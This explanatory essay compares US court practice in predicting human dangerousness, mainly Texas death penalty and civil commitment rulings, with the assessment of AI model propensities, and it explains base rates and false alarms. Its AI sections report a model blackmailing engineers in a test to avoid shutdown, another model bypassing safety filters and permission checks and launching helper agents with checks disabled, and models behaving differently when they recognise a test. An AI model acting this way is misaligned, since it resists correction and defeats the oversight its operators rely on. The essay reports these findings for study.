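# Legal experience with predicting human dangerousness and what it implies for assessing AI propensities

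## What is predicted, and how predictions go wrong

A prediction of dangerousness is an estimate that a particular person is likely to do serious harm. Courts have relied on such estimates for more than half a century in deciding whom to confine, whom to release and, in parts of the United States, whom to execute. More recently, AI developers, researchers and regulators have started to ask a similar question about AI models, which is whether a model that could do harm would do it. No court seems to have ruled yet on an assessment of that question, and no study seems to have compared the two practices directly, so any lessons from one for the other have to be inferred from separate evidence about each.

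Quite a few legal decisions involve predicting future violence. *Predicting the Risk of Future Dangerousness* (Phillips, 2012) lists bail, sex offender registration and several more. Three settings have produced many rulings and follow-up studies. In capital sentencing, a jury chooses between death and prison for someone convicted of murder. In Texas, it can choose death only if the jurors agree that the defendant would probably commit further violence. In civil commitment, a court orders a person into a psychiatric hospital, sometimes before that person has hurt anyone. In parole, a board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison.

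A legal finding of dangerousness means that a person is likely enough to do serious harm to justify a restriction. The finding combines an estimate of probability, which later events can support or contradict, with a judgment about how much risk the public should tolerate, which data cannot settle.

The predicted harm can be vague too. *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* (2013), a study of capital murderers in Texas prisons, points out that jurors get no clear definition of "probability", "criminal acts of violence" or even "society". The meaning of "society" matters because a capital defendant who escapes a death sentence almost always gets life without parole, so the people at risk are guards and other prisoners. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court let psychiatrists testify about this kind of future violence.

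### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Almost any adult can injure someone, so the legal question about a person's dangerousness is nearly all about tendency. In AI models, ability and tendency can diverge, and researchers call them capability and propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do in given circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

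Anthropic's tests of its Claude models provide a clear example. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in that test. The newer models can surely still write a threatening email, so the change is in their propensity to do it, at least in that scenario.

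*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, longer technical account) found that training a model on scenarios much like the test lowered its measured rate of misbehavior without improving its results on separate audits. A low rate may therefore reflect a changed tendency or little more than practice at the test.

Propensities also differ from capabilities in that a tendency can be too strong or too weak, whereas more capability should not make a model worse at a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and both are wrong even if they can calculate the averages.

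Researchers use the word "propensity" in somewhat different senses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues include stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) defines propensity as the likelihood that a model will pursue harmful actions if someone gives it the means. It credits the idea partly to human risk assessment, where evaluators look at intent as well as ability. This narrower meaning is much closer to what a court wants to know about a defendant.

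The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of large-scale risk. The capabilities include offensive hacking skill and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include "lawlessness", a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and "lack of performance reliability". The last of these looks at least partly like a shortage of capability, so even this official text does not separate the two categories perfectly.

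### Three ways to reach a prediction

An expert using clinical judgment weighs the case without a fixed formula. A psychiatrist might interview the person, read the records, ask what set off earlier violence and then form a view. According to Phillips, critics complain that such a view may rest on little more than intuition and experience, and that two clinicians may weigh the same facts differently.

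An actuarial tool is a fixed scoring rule that links a person's recorded traits to the rate of harm in a group that researchers have already studied. Car insurers price young drivers in much the same way. The Texas study gives its formula in enough detail to follow. Take a 21-year-old capital murderer who scored 6 on an education test, has been in prison before and belongs to a gang. The sum is

−0.760 − (0.064 × 21) − (0.041 × 6) + 0.874 + 0.641 = −0.835

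where the first number is a constant, age and education pull the total down, and prior prison and gang membership push it up. The result is the logarithm of the odds of committing an assault in the first year of the sentence. Converted to a probability, it comes to 30.2%. That is more than six times the average for the group, and yet a prisoner with this profile will more likely than not assault nobody that year.

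Structured professional judgment falls between the two. The expert rates a set list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, then decides on a level of risk without calculating a binding score. Supporters of actuarial tools value them for avoiding clinician bias. Critics usually reply that a formula describes people similar to those in the original sample, and the person in the courtroom may not be one of them. The same arithmetic applies to the result of any of these methods.

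### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 1,000 people are assessed, and 100 of them would commit a violent act within the next few years. The base rate, which is the proportion of a group that does the predicted thing in a stated period, is then 10%. Suppose also that a test correctly classifies 70% of the people who would commit a violent act and 70% of those who would not.

| | Would become violent | Would not | Total |
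|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags as dangerous | 70 (true positives) | 270 (false positives) | 340 |
| Test does not flag | 30 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case that the test flags as harmful but that would not have been. In this example, the test flags 270 people wrongly and 70 correctly. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who turn out to be violent, is 70 out of 340, or about 21%. So although the test is "70% accurate", it is wrong about roughly four in five of the people it flags.

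This surprises nearly everyone at first, and the reason is just the size of the groups. Thirty percent of 900 is a lot more people than 70% of 100. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of violent people the test catches and *c* the share of non-violent people it clears, then

positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / [(*s* × *b*) + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)]

If the base rate were 1% and the test stayed the same, 10 of 1,000 people would become violent. The test would catch 7 of them but also flag 297 of the other 990, so only about 2% of those flagged would become violent. To raise that share to half, the test would have to clear more than 99% of the harmless people instead of 70%. At a base rate of 50%, about 70% of the people flagged by the original test would become violent.

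Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a test identifies violent people. In the 10% example, the test is right about 700 of 1,000 people. Predicting that nobody would be violent would be right about 900 but would miss every violent person.

Whether 270 false alarms are acceptable for the sake of 70 correct ones depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are confined, the law detains almost four people needlessly for each person it stops from committing violence, which makes sense only if preventing one violent act is worth at least that many wrongful detentions. At the 1% base rate, the ratio is about 42 to 1. A flag that led only to an extra appointment with a parole officer would be much easier to defend.

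Base rates depend heavily on what counts as violence. The Texas study followed 1,962 capital murderers through one year in prison. One in 6 broke a rule in a way that could have led to violence, 1 in 22 committed an assault, and 1 in 82 committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. An expert who talks about "violence" without specifying which kind could therefore mean something that 17% of these prisoners did or something that about 1% did. The rates also depend on how long the study lasts, and one year leaves out whatever happens in the decades after it.

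For AI models, the relevant rates can be even lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launched helper agents with those checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs.

If the true rate were 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 bad ones. A monitor that is right 99% of the time about both good and bad completions would catch 99 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. The actual rate could be higher, since Anthropic's figure covers only what its monitoring caught. That figure is also a share of outputs, whereas a court has to predict a person's behavior over months or years. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 completions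 will do so about 100 times in a million.

### Good ranking, bad predictions

Studies of risk tools usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who became violent above a randomly chosen person who did not. Ranking people at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which is both an advantage and a problem. The invented test above has an AUC of 0.70. If we draw one violent and one non-violent person at random, the test flags only the violent one 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). It treats the two alike 42% of the time, which counts as half a success, so the AUC is 49% + 21% = 70%. The calculation does not use the number of people in each group, so the AUC stays at 0.70 when the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though the share of alarms that are correct drops from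 21% to 2%.

The Texas study describes earlier research on 110 former death row prisoners, in which three of four statistical models predicted serious assaults with an AUC of 0.80 or more, which is good by the standards of the field. But because serious assaults were so uncommon, predictions of violence in the high-risk group were wrong three times out of four, while the low-risk and medium-risk predictions were almost always right.

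The Texas study calls this "a false-positive rate of 75 percent", but statisticians normally use that phrase for the share of harmless people whom a test flags, which is 30% in the example of 1,000 people. The 75% is the share of flagged people who were harmless. A reader who confuses the two can badly misjudge how well a tool works.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a tool assigns a 20% risk to each person in a large group, about 20% of them should become violent. A tool can be well calibrated and fail at ranking people by risk, or the reverse. For example, a tool that gave everyone the group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

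The opposite failure is more worrying in court. If researchers develop the 70% test in a group with a 10% base rate and an expert then uses it in a group with a 1% base rate, the expert could testify that a flagged person has a 21% chance of violence when the real figure is about 2%. The AUC may be the same in both groups. *Risky Business* (2011), an article on the pressures that evaluators face, calls base rates perhaps the most notable problem in the field, because they vary so widely between groups that tools lose accuracy outside their validation samples.

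### Mistakes that nobody sees

Evaluators have reasons to lean toward predicting violence. If a clinician calls someone safe and that person then kills a relative, there may be headlines, a lawsuit and lasting damage to the hospital. A clinician who wrongly calls someone dangerous shares the responsibility with the court or parole board that makes the final decision. *Risky Business* finds pressure toward overprediction in civil commitment, sentencing and release decisions, though it concedes that few researchers have measured how wrong predictions affect the people who make them. It also reports that professionals and lay people overpredict violence even when they know the base rate, but this claim warrants some caution because it cites only a single conference presentation as support.

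Confinement then hides the error, because a person locked up as dangerous can't disprove the prediction by living peacefully outside. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. A board's mistaken release may make the evening news, but a court can repeat the opposite mistake for decades without any feedback, unless something forces it to release people it would rather have kept.

Experts' opinions may also shift toward the side that hired them, a tendency known as adversarial allegiance. Even a consistent and impartial test can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the trait it is supposed to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of an extraversion questionnaire, which is valid only if people who score high on it also act like extraverts in daily life. They doubt that written questions about hypothetical dilemmas are valid in this sense for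 AI agents, which act through software tools in settings far messier than a short prompt. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result, much as a prisoner might in front of a parole board.

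## Court rulings on predictions of violence in death penalty cases

In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, largely because juries imposed it so unevenly. Texas passed a replacement the following year. Under the new law, after convicting someone of capital murder, the jury answered up to three questions at a separate hearing. It had to decide whether the defendant had killed deliberately and expected someone to die, and whether "there is a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and so be "a continuing threat to society". If the evidence suggested that the victim had provoked the killing, the jury also had to decide whether the defendant's response was unreasonable. According to *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the defendant was sentenced to death if the jury answered yes to every question and to life in prison if it answered no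 to any. All twelve jurors had to agree to answer yes, and ten had to agree to answer no.

In practice, whether a defendant was sentenced to death depended almost entirely on the jury's answer to the question about future violence. Justice Harry Blackmun explained why in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas conviction for capital murder already required an intentional or knowing killing, so jurors who had just convicted someone would almost automatically answer yes to the question about deliberateness. Provocation did not come up in either case.

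In 1991, Texas changed the questions jurors answer in death penalty cases. It dropped the one about deliberateness and added one about whether anything in the defendant's background, character or crime justifies a life sentence instead. It kept the question about future violence, and a "no" answer still rules out execution.

Prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt only that there is a "probability" of future violence, and that word is undefined. Two jurors could therefore agree that the 21-year-old gang member had a 30.2% risk of assault and still disagree about whether he should be sentenced to death. A juror who thinks "a probability" means "more likely than not" would answer no, while one who thinks it means "a real chance" would answer yes.

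### Why the Supreme Court accepted the question

Jerry Jurek was 22 when he killed Wendy Adams, a 10-year-old girl. At his sentencing hearing, several witnesses said he had a bad reputation. His father said Jurek had worked steadily since leaving school and helped support the family. No one with psychiatric training testified. The jury answered yes to both of its questions, including one about future violence. Jurek's lawyers later argued that this question was unconstitutionally vague because it asked jurors to predict human behavior.

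Three U.S. Supreme Court justices wrote the main opinion, and four more, including Blackmun, agreed with the result. The three conceded that prediction is hard but said that it is not impossible and that the legal system depends on it. A judge deciding on bail has to predict what the defendant will do if released, as do judges choosing a sentence and parole boards considering a release. The three said that a Texas jury was doing basically the same thing, and that it needed to have all the relevant information about the defendant.

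The passage shows that courts often have to predict dangerousness, but it doesn't show that they do it well, because it gives no figures on how often such predictions come true. A bail judge has to make a prediction, whereas Texas chose to require one for death sentences. Georgia and Florida, whose death penalty laws the Court approved on the same day, relied on lists of aggravating circumstances, such as killing for hire or during another serious crime. Most of these concern things the defendant has already done, which a jury can check against evidence.

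The justices also worried that the Texas statute didn't mention any reasons for mercy, which the Constitution requires juries to be able to consider. The state's highest criminal court had promised to read the question about violence broadly, so that jurors could take into account the defendant's age, criminal record and emotional state, and the justices accepted this. But a reason for mercy can also be a reason to expect violence. Youth, for example, makes many people more forgiving, but it also raises the predicted risk of assault in the Texas prison formula. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the Court recognized the same problem with intellectual disability, which is why Texas later added a separate question about mercy.

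Jurek escaped execution for an unrelated reason. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction because of how the police had obtained one of his confessions, and he later received a life sentence.

### The testimony against Thomas Barefoot

*Jurek* left open whether prosecutors could call experts to make the prediction. In November 1978, a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. He had two earlier convictions for drug offenses and two for illegally possessing firearms, none of which involved violence. He had also escaped from a New Mexico jail, where he was awaiting trial on charges that included statutory rape. Witnesses from five states told the jury that he had a bad reputation but described no specific acts.

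The prosecution then called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, whose testimony took up more than half the hearing. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. The prosecutor read out a long hypothetical question that described a man with Barefoot's record, reputation and crime, and asked what such a man would do in future. Holbrook diagnosed the man as a "criminal sociopath" and predicted further violence, in prison or out of it. Grigson put Barefoot "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopathy and said the chance of further violence was "one hundred percent and absolute".

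Barefoot's lawyer challenged them by asking about studies showing that psychiatrists predict violence badly. Holbrook said that he knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson said that he hadn't read most of them, that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions, and that the American Psychiatric Association (APA) did not accept them. The defense called no expert of its own. After an hour, the jury returned the answers that required a death sentence.

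When the case reached the Supreme Court, the APA filed a brief on Barefoot's side. It called the unreliability of long-term predictions of violence "an established fact within the profession" and estimated, from follow-up studies of psychiatric patients, that two out of three were wrong. This contradicted Grigson, who had cited his profession's views against the research. The brief came more than four years after the trial, too late for the jurors to consider it.

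### If jurors can predict, can experts?

Justice Byron White wrote for a majority of five, and Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the outcome but not the opinion. White reasoned from *Jurek* that if untrained jurors can sensibly predict whether someone will be violent, it makes little sense to say that psychiatrists, of all people, know too little to testify. Barring them, he wrote, would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel".

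Blackmun's reply to this argument in *Barefoot* was that jurors don't treat a psychiatrist as just one more person with an opinion. A doctor who speaks of "reasonable psychiatric certainty" sounds as if he is reporting a finding, but according to the APA, psychiatrists had no special skill at predicting dangerousness, and a layperson with the right statistics could do at least as well. Courts already excluded lie detector results for fear that jurors would overrate them, even though a conservative estimate cited by Blackmun put experienced examiners' accuracy at 80 to 90%. An expert who is no worse than a layperson at predicting violence can still do harm simply because jurors think the expert is better.

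In a magazine article published four months before Barefoot's trial, Grigson said that any man off the street who saw what these defendants had done would say the same things he did. But he thought jurors "feel a little better when a psychiatrist says it".

Some evidence supported White. The federal district court that reviewed the case had found that predictions become much more accurate when a person has a pattern of assaults. Blackmun accepted that past violence makes future violence more likely, but pointed out that anyone can use that fact and that Barefoot had no such pattern. Texas argued that Barefoot's bad reputation must have reflected repeated violent crimes. Blackmun called this "simply absurd", and he seems right, since none of the witnesses had described a violent act.

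A prediction can be wrong more often than right and still be informative, as it would be for the young gang member. Blackmun therefore claimed too much when he treated predictions that are wrong two times out of three as worse than a coin flip and so almost worthless. Whether the psychiatrists' predictions were informative depends on the base rate, which the "two out of three" figure leaves out. The figure still strongly undermines Grigson's "one hundred percent", and it is a serious problem for the prosecution if "a probability" means more than half.

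### Do other legal predictions justify this one?

White next argued that if predictions of violence were too unreliable for Barefoot's sentencing, they would also be in doubt wherever else courts used them. He gave the example of civil commitment, where the Court had already said that psychiatrists and psychologists must interpret the facts about whether a patient is dangerous.

Blackmun answered that those other predictions are often easier and that mistakes in them are less final. Psychiatrists predict violence much better over the next few days, which is what an emergency commitment requires, than over the next decade. A hospital can also keep watching a patient and reverse its decision, which is impossible after an execution. The APA considered such follow-up essential for anyone who made these predictions at all.

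*Jurek*'s comparison with parole is harder for Blackmun to answer, because parole boards also have to predict behavior years ahead. Parole decisions differ from death sentences mostly in what happens after a mistake. A prisoner who is wrongly refused parole can apply again, so a court could accept weak evidence about parole and reject the same evidence about execution. White declined to make that distinction. He saw no constitutional barrier to applying the ordinary rules on expert testimony in a death penalty case.

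The Court used the same reasoning to reject the complaint that neither psychiatrist had met Barefoot. White noted that experts in ordinary trials often answer hypothetical questions, and that the defense could have asked one based on its own version of the facts. Under the APA's ethical code, however, a psychiatrist should not offer a professional opinion without an examination. Fred Fason, a psychiatrist who testified for Barefoot at a later hearing, said that if a medical student gave him the facts in the hypothetical, he would be 90% suspicious of a sociopathic personality. But he said he would call that an initial impression and would not make a diagnosis before examining the patient.

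### Will cross-examination expose a bad prediction?

White's last and most important argument was that courts ordinarily admit relevant evidence and let the jury decide how much to trust it. If the psychiatrists were wrong, the defense could cross-examine them and call its own experts. White observed that the APA had not claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about future violence, "only most of the time", and argued that a jury could sort the good predictions from the bad.

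White even thought that Grigson's certainty helped the defense, because an extreme claim is easier to attack. He cited Fason, who said that a doctor claiming to be "100% sure" about a patient he had never examined would be thrown off the hospital staff for arrogance. But Fason said this to a judge in 1982, and the jury that sentenced Barefoot never heard it. White wrote that the defense could have presented similar testimony at trial and had not tried. Texas law at the time offered a defendant without money $500 for both investigation and experts.

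Blackmun thought that a defense expert would not have solved the problem, because an honest one can say at most that nobody knows whether the defendant will be violent. Jurors must still answer that question, so they will be tempted to believe the expert who offers an answer. Cross-examination works best on a claim that has visible steps. A lawyer can ask about a wrong number in a formula but has much less to ask about an intuition. On whether jurors can tell good predictions from bad, Blackmun cited a study in which judges, who should be harder to impress than jurors, accepted psychiatrists' predictions in 86.7% of commitment cases.

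Barefoot's trial gives little reason for confidence in White's argument. The defense lawyer raised the relevant studies, but one witness dismissed them and the other said he hadn't read them. One trial can't show how juries behave in general, and these jurors might well have chosen death for the killer of a police officer without hearing from any psychiatrist. But the U.S. Supreme Court said there was "no doubt" that the testimony had made a death sentence more likely.

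Texas executed Barefoot on October 30, 1984. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling the Court's "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history", but the Court has never overruled it.

### The right to a warning

Grigson's testimony had led the Court to overturn a death sentence in *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), two years before *Barefoot*. A judge had ordered a psychiatric examination to find out whether Ernest Smith was fit to stand trial, and Grigson interviewed him in jail for about 90 minutes. Smith's lawyers did not know that the interview would also cover his future dangerousness, and nobody warned Smith that the state could use his answers against him. Grigson later told the sentencing jury that Smith was a severe sociopath who would commit more crimes.

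The Court held that this violated Smith's right not to incriminate himself and his right to a lawyer's help. The APA had asked the Court to go further and ban all psychiatric predictions of danger in capital sentencing, but the Court did not decide that question. White later cited *Smith* as having rejected the APA's view. Blackmun objected that it had not, and he seems to be right, since the Court had settled the case on narrower grounds.

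Together, the two rulings gave prosecutors an incentive to use the method that the APA considered unethical, in which a psychiatrist answers a hypothetical question without ever meeting the defendant. A psychiatrist who examines a defendant for the prosecution has to respect the defendant's rights to silence and to a lawyer, but these requirements don't arise when there is no examination.

### Reliability rules after 1993

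Ten years after his dissent, Blackmun wrote the majority opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. The Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Grigson's method would surely have failed nearly all of these criteria.

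But *Daubert* changed little in death penalty cases. It interpreted the rules of evidence for federal courts, and most capital trials take place in state courts. *Barefoot* was about what the Constitution forbids. White had already made this distinction in a 1983 footnote, when he dismissed Blackmun's examples of excluded scientific evidence because they came from evidence law. A state could therefore adopt a strict test for experts, a loose one or none at all, and under *Barefoot* the Constitution would not stop prosecutors from calling a psychiatrist.

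Texas already had a reliability test from a 1992 case about DNA evidence. In *Nenno v. State* (1998), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, approved a looser version for fields such as psychology. It asks whether the field is legitimate, whether the testimony falls within it and whether the expert properly applies its principles. The expert in *Nenno* was an FBI agent who had studied sex crimes against children and testified about the defendant's future danger. The weakness of this test is that experts in a legitimate field can still give unreliable testimony. Psychiatry is a legitimate field, for example, but that doesn't show that psychiatrists can predict violence twenty years ahead. The court upheld Eric Nenno's sentence, and Texas executed him in 2008.

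Psychiatrists continued to predict dangerousness in capital cases. In a 1998 lecture to forensic colleagues, the Dallas psychiatrist Dekleva listed such predictions among psychiatrists' roles in these cases. The APA had expelled Grigson in 1995 for diagnosing people without examining them and for claiming certainty in his predictions.

Some judges in Texas cases objected to these predictions. Marvin Teague of the Court of Criminal Appeals, dissenting in *Bennett v. State* (1989), discussed Grigson's nickname, "Dr. Death", which he had earned by testifying for the prosecution in so many capital trials. Emilio Garza, a federal appeals judge, made the most direct demand for evidence in *Flores v. Johnson* (2000). A psychiatrist who had never met Miguel Flores had told the jury that he would be dangerous. Garza went through the *Daubert* questions and found nothing to suggest that the psychiatrist's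 method worked. He still voted against Flores because *Barefoot* was binding on his court, and Texas executed Flores that November.

### *Coble v. State*

A Texas court rejected this sort of testimony in 2010. Billie Wayne Coble had killed his estranged wife's parents and brother in 1989. He won a new sentencing hearing, and in 2008 the psychiatrist Richard Coons told the second jury that Coble would probably be violent in the future. Coons had told the first jury the same thing in 1990. In the 18 years between the hearings, Coble had lived on death row without a disciplinary report.

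Coons said under questioning that he considered a person's history of violence, attitude toward violence, personality and conscience, the crime itself, and whether the person would be in prison. These factors were sensible, but he had put the list together himself, could not name a study that supported it, and didn't know whether other psychiatrists used it. He had also never checked whether his earlier predictions had come true. The Court of Criminal Appeals concluded that the prosecution had not shown the method to be reliable and that the trial judge should have kept the testimony out.

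A footnote in *Barefoot* lists "Dr. Richard Koons" among the witnesses whom Texas called in 1982 to say that psychiatrists can predict violence accurately if they have enough information. He was very probably the same man as the expert in the later case. If so, an expert whose confidence helped persuade the Supreme Court turned out, 28 years later, to have no evidence that his method worked.

Coble still lost his appeal, and Texas executed him in February 2019. The court decided that the mistake was harmless, meaning that it had not significantly affected the outcome. The jury had heard about the three murders and Coble's earlier violence toward women, a defense expert had answered Coons, and the prosecutor had hardly relied on Coons's testimony in closing. Courts normally treat errors on appeal this way, and the decision may well have been right on these facts. But this approach makes the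 reliability rule rather weak, because courts are most likely to find a bad expert's testimony harmless when prosecutors have the most frightening evidence against the defendant.

The ruling also did not change constitutional law. *Coble* concerns Texas evidence law and one psychiatrist's method, so an expert with a better method can still testify in Texas. The ruling does not bind other states.

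### Race as a predictor

Duane Buck's case raised the separate question of whether a court must ignore some traits even if someone claims that they predict violence. Buck killed his former girlfriend and a man in Houston in 1995. At his sentencing hearing, his own lawyer called Walter Quijano, a psychologist who thought that Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison. In his report, Quijano listed race among the statistical factors and wrote that being Black meant an "increased probability" of violence. The prosecutor got him to confirm this in front of the jury.

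In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Buck. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that no competent defense lawyer would have introduced expert testimony that Buck's race made him more likely to be violent, and that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. Texas argued that race had come up only briefly. Roberts answered that even a small amount of such testimony could be deadly, because it presented an old prejudice to jurors as an expert's finding.

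The Court did not need to examine Quijano's statistics, because a death sentence could not rest on race even if race did correlate with violence in some set of records. Testing could not have overcome this objection, unlike the one in *Coble*, where the court might have accepted Coons's method if he had tested it.

In 2000 the Texas attorney general admitted that Quijano's testimony about race was improper in several cases. The other defendants got new hearings, but the state kept defending Buck's sentence. After the 2017 ruling, prosecutors agreed to a life sentence.

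### Beliefs and lyrics in the cases of 2026

Prosecutors can also argue that a defendant is dangerous without calling a psychiatrist. Three cases that reached a decision or an execution in 2026 show how much freedom they have to do so. All three juries reached their verdicts before *Coble*, so the prosecutors' arguments were not a response to it.

Irving Davis raped and murdered 15-year-old Melissa Medina in 2001. He was sentenced to death, won a new sentencing hearing and was sentenced to death again. At the second hearing, the prosecution introduced his drawings, writings and books to show that he was a Satanist, and its expert on Satanism testified that various Satanic texts call for killing people. A defense expert replied that the Church of Satan doesn't mean this literally. Davis said his belief was symbolic and non-violent. According to prison records, he had identified as a Satanist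 since 2005, four years after the murder.

The main precedent was *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), in which prosecutors had told a jury that the defendant belonged to a white racist prison gang, the Aryan Brotherhood. The Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment because the evidence proved only that he held abstract beliefs. But the Court said that membership in a group that endorses killing an identifiable group of people, for example, might be relevant to whether a defendant will be dangerous in the future. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, quoted that example in an earlier order in Davis's case.

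In June 2026 the court ruled against Davis. In *Davis v. Guerrero*, Judge Jerry Smith (2026) found this evidence stronger than that in *Dawson* because Davis's own papers connected his beliefs to violence. The state court had also heard that some people had committed murder in the name of Satan, and had treated this as proof that the group was violent. Smith accepted that this allows "associational guilt" in a broad sense. But no Supreme Court decision clearly forbade it, and a 1996 federal law stops federal courts from overturning a state ruling unless it was unreasonable by a very demanding standard. Even a clear error doesn't meet that standard, and Smith did not think the state court had made one.

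The Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF) had filed a brief for Davis. In its summary, *Davis v. Guerrero (2025)* (2025), FFRF objected that Texas had in effect argued that Davis was dangerous because some other Satanists had been violent. This is a very weak basis for a prediction. Some Satanists have killed people, but so have some members of nearly every large group. The jury would need to know what share of people with beliefs like Davis's become violent, and how that compares with other men convicted of similar murders. A list of murders doesn't show either. Davis's own writings are better evidence because they are at least about him, but nobody seems to have measured how well such writings predict violence in prison. The ruling left his death sentence in place.

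James Broadnax was 19 at the time of a robbery near Dallas in which two people died. Prosecutors gave his jury more than 40 pages of rap lyrics he had written, as evidence that he would be dangerous. His lawyer told the Supreme Court that jurors asked twice to see the lyrics during deliberations, Death Penalty News (2026) reported. The requests suggest that jurors took the lyrics seriously, but don't show what they concluded from them. Broadnax's cousin, Demarius Cummings, later signed a confession saying he had persuaded Broadnax to take the blame because Broadnax had no criminal history, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A criminal record is one of the first things the Court in *Jurek* expected jurors to look at when judging future danger. Violent lyrics are a poor substitute, because writing about violence is normal in rap and most people who do it don't kill anyone.

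The Supreme Court turned down Broadnax's appeal about the lyrics on April 27, 2026, and refused to stop his execution three days later. Newsday reported that Texas put him to death that evening. The decision to turn down the appeal set no precedent on whether lyrics can serve as evidence of future violence.

Ker'Sean Ramey's case bears on White's faith in defense lawyers. A jury convicted him in 2007 of killing three people during a robbery in the small town of Edna. Runnels (2026), in *Second man convicted of Texas murders faces Wednesday execution*, reports that his appeals focused on claims that racial bias had affected his almost all-white jury and that his lawyer worked full-time as a dentist and had no experience of death penalty trials. The courts rejected these appeals. But *Barefoot* allows weak predictions into court on the assumption that someone competent will expose their flaws,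 and a part-time lawyer would probably struggle to do that. Texas executed Ramey on September 23, 2026. Graczyk and Stengle (2026), in *Texas executes man for a triple killing*, reported that he was the sixth person the state had put to death that year.

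## Court rulings on predictions in civil commitment

Civil commitment is for treatment or public safety rather than punishment, so it doesn't require a crime and can follow a completed prison sentence. The usual grounds are a mental disorder combined with a danger to oneself or others. Commitment often has no fixed end date, so the state may hold the person until doctors or a court decide that the danger has passed.

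In *Barefoot*, Justice White defended psychiatric predictions in death penalty cases partly by noting that commitment hearings already depended on them. The Supreme Court had doubts about the predictions in commitment hearings too, but it responded mostly by adding conditions and procedures, and it kept letting the experts testify.

### Confining someone harmless

In 1957, a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson to a state hospital after his father reported that he had delusions. Donaldson was held there for almost 15 years. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), there was no evidence that he had ever endangered anyone, and he had supported himself for about 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him in 1963, and a college friend made a similar offer four times. The hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every offer.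 He later testified that he thought Donaldson would not adjust to life outside, but he couldn't remember why. Soon after O'Connor retired, Donaldson was released with the staff's support and immediately found a responsible job in hotel administration.

The justices agreed unanimously that mental illness alone does not justify locking up a person who is not dangerous and can live safely outside, alone or with help from family or friends. Even a confinement that was lawful at first has to end when the reason for it no longer exists.

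A jury had found Donaldson harmless, so the Court did not have to rule on how to predict danger. The case is still useful as evidence because confinement usually hides mistaken predictions of danger. O'Connor's retirement led to Donaldson's release, which tested O'Connor's prediction and showed it was wrong.

### How sure does a court have to be?

Frank O'Neal Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that the state had good grounds for calling him dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous, citing his threats and several assaults in hospitals.

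In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong the proof must be to commit someone. An ordinary lawsuit over money requires showing only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that these standards divide the risk of a mistake between the two sides. The ordinary civil standard splits it about equally, which he thought unfair to someone who might lose his freedom. The Court also declined to require the criminal standard and settled on "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the two.

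One of Burger's reasons was that a criminal jury decides whether something happened, while a commitment hearing depends on how experts interpret the facts about a patient. He wrote that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Requiring such proof could keep very sick people from getting treatment. He also thought a mistaken commitment was easier to correct than a mistaken conviction, because of doctors' continued observation of the patient and the concern of family and friends.

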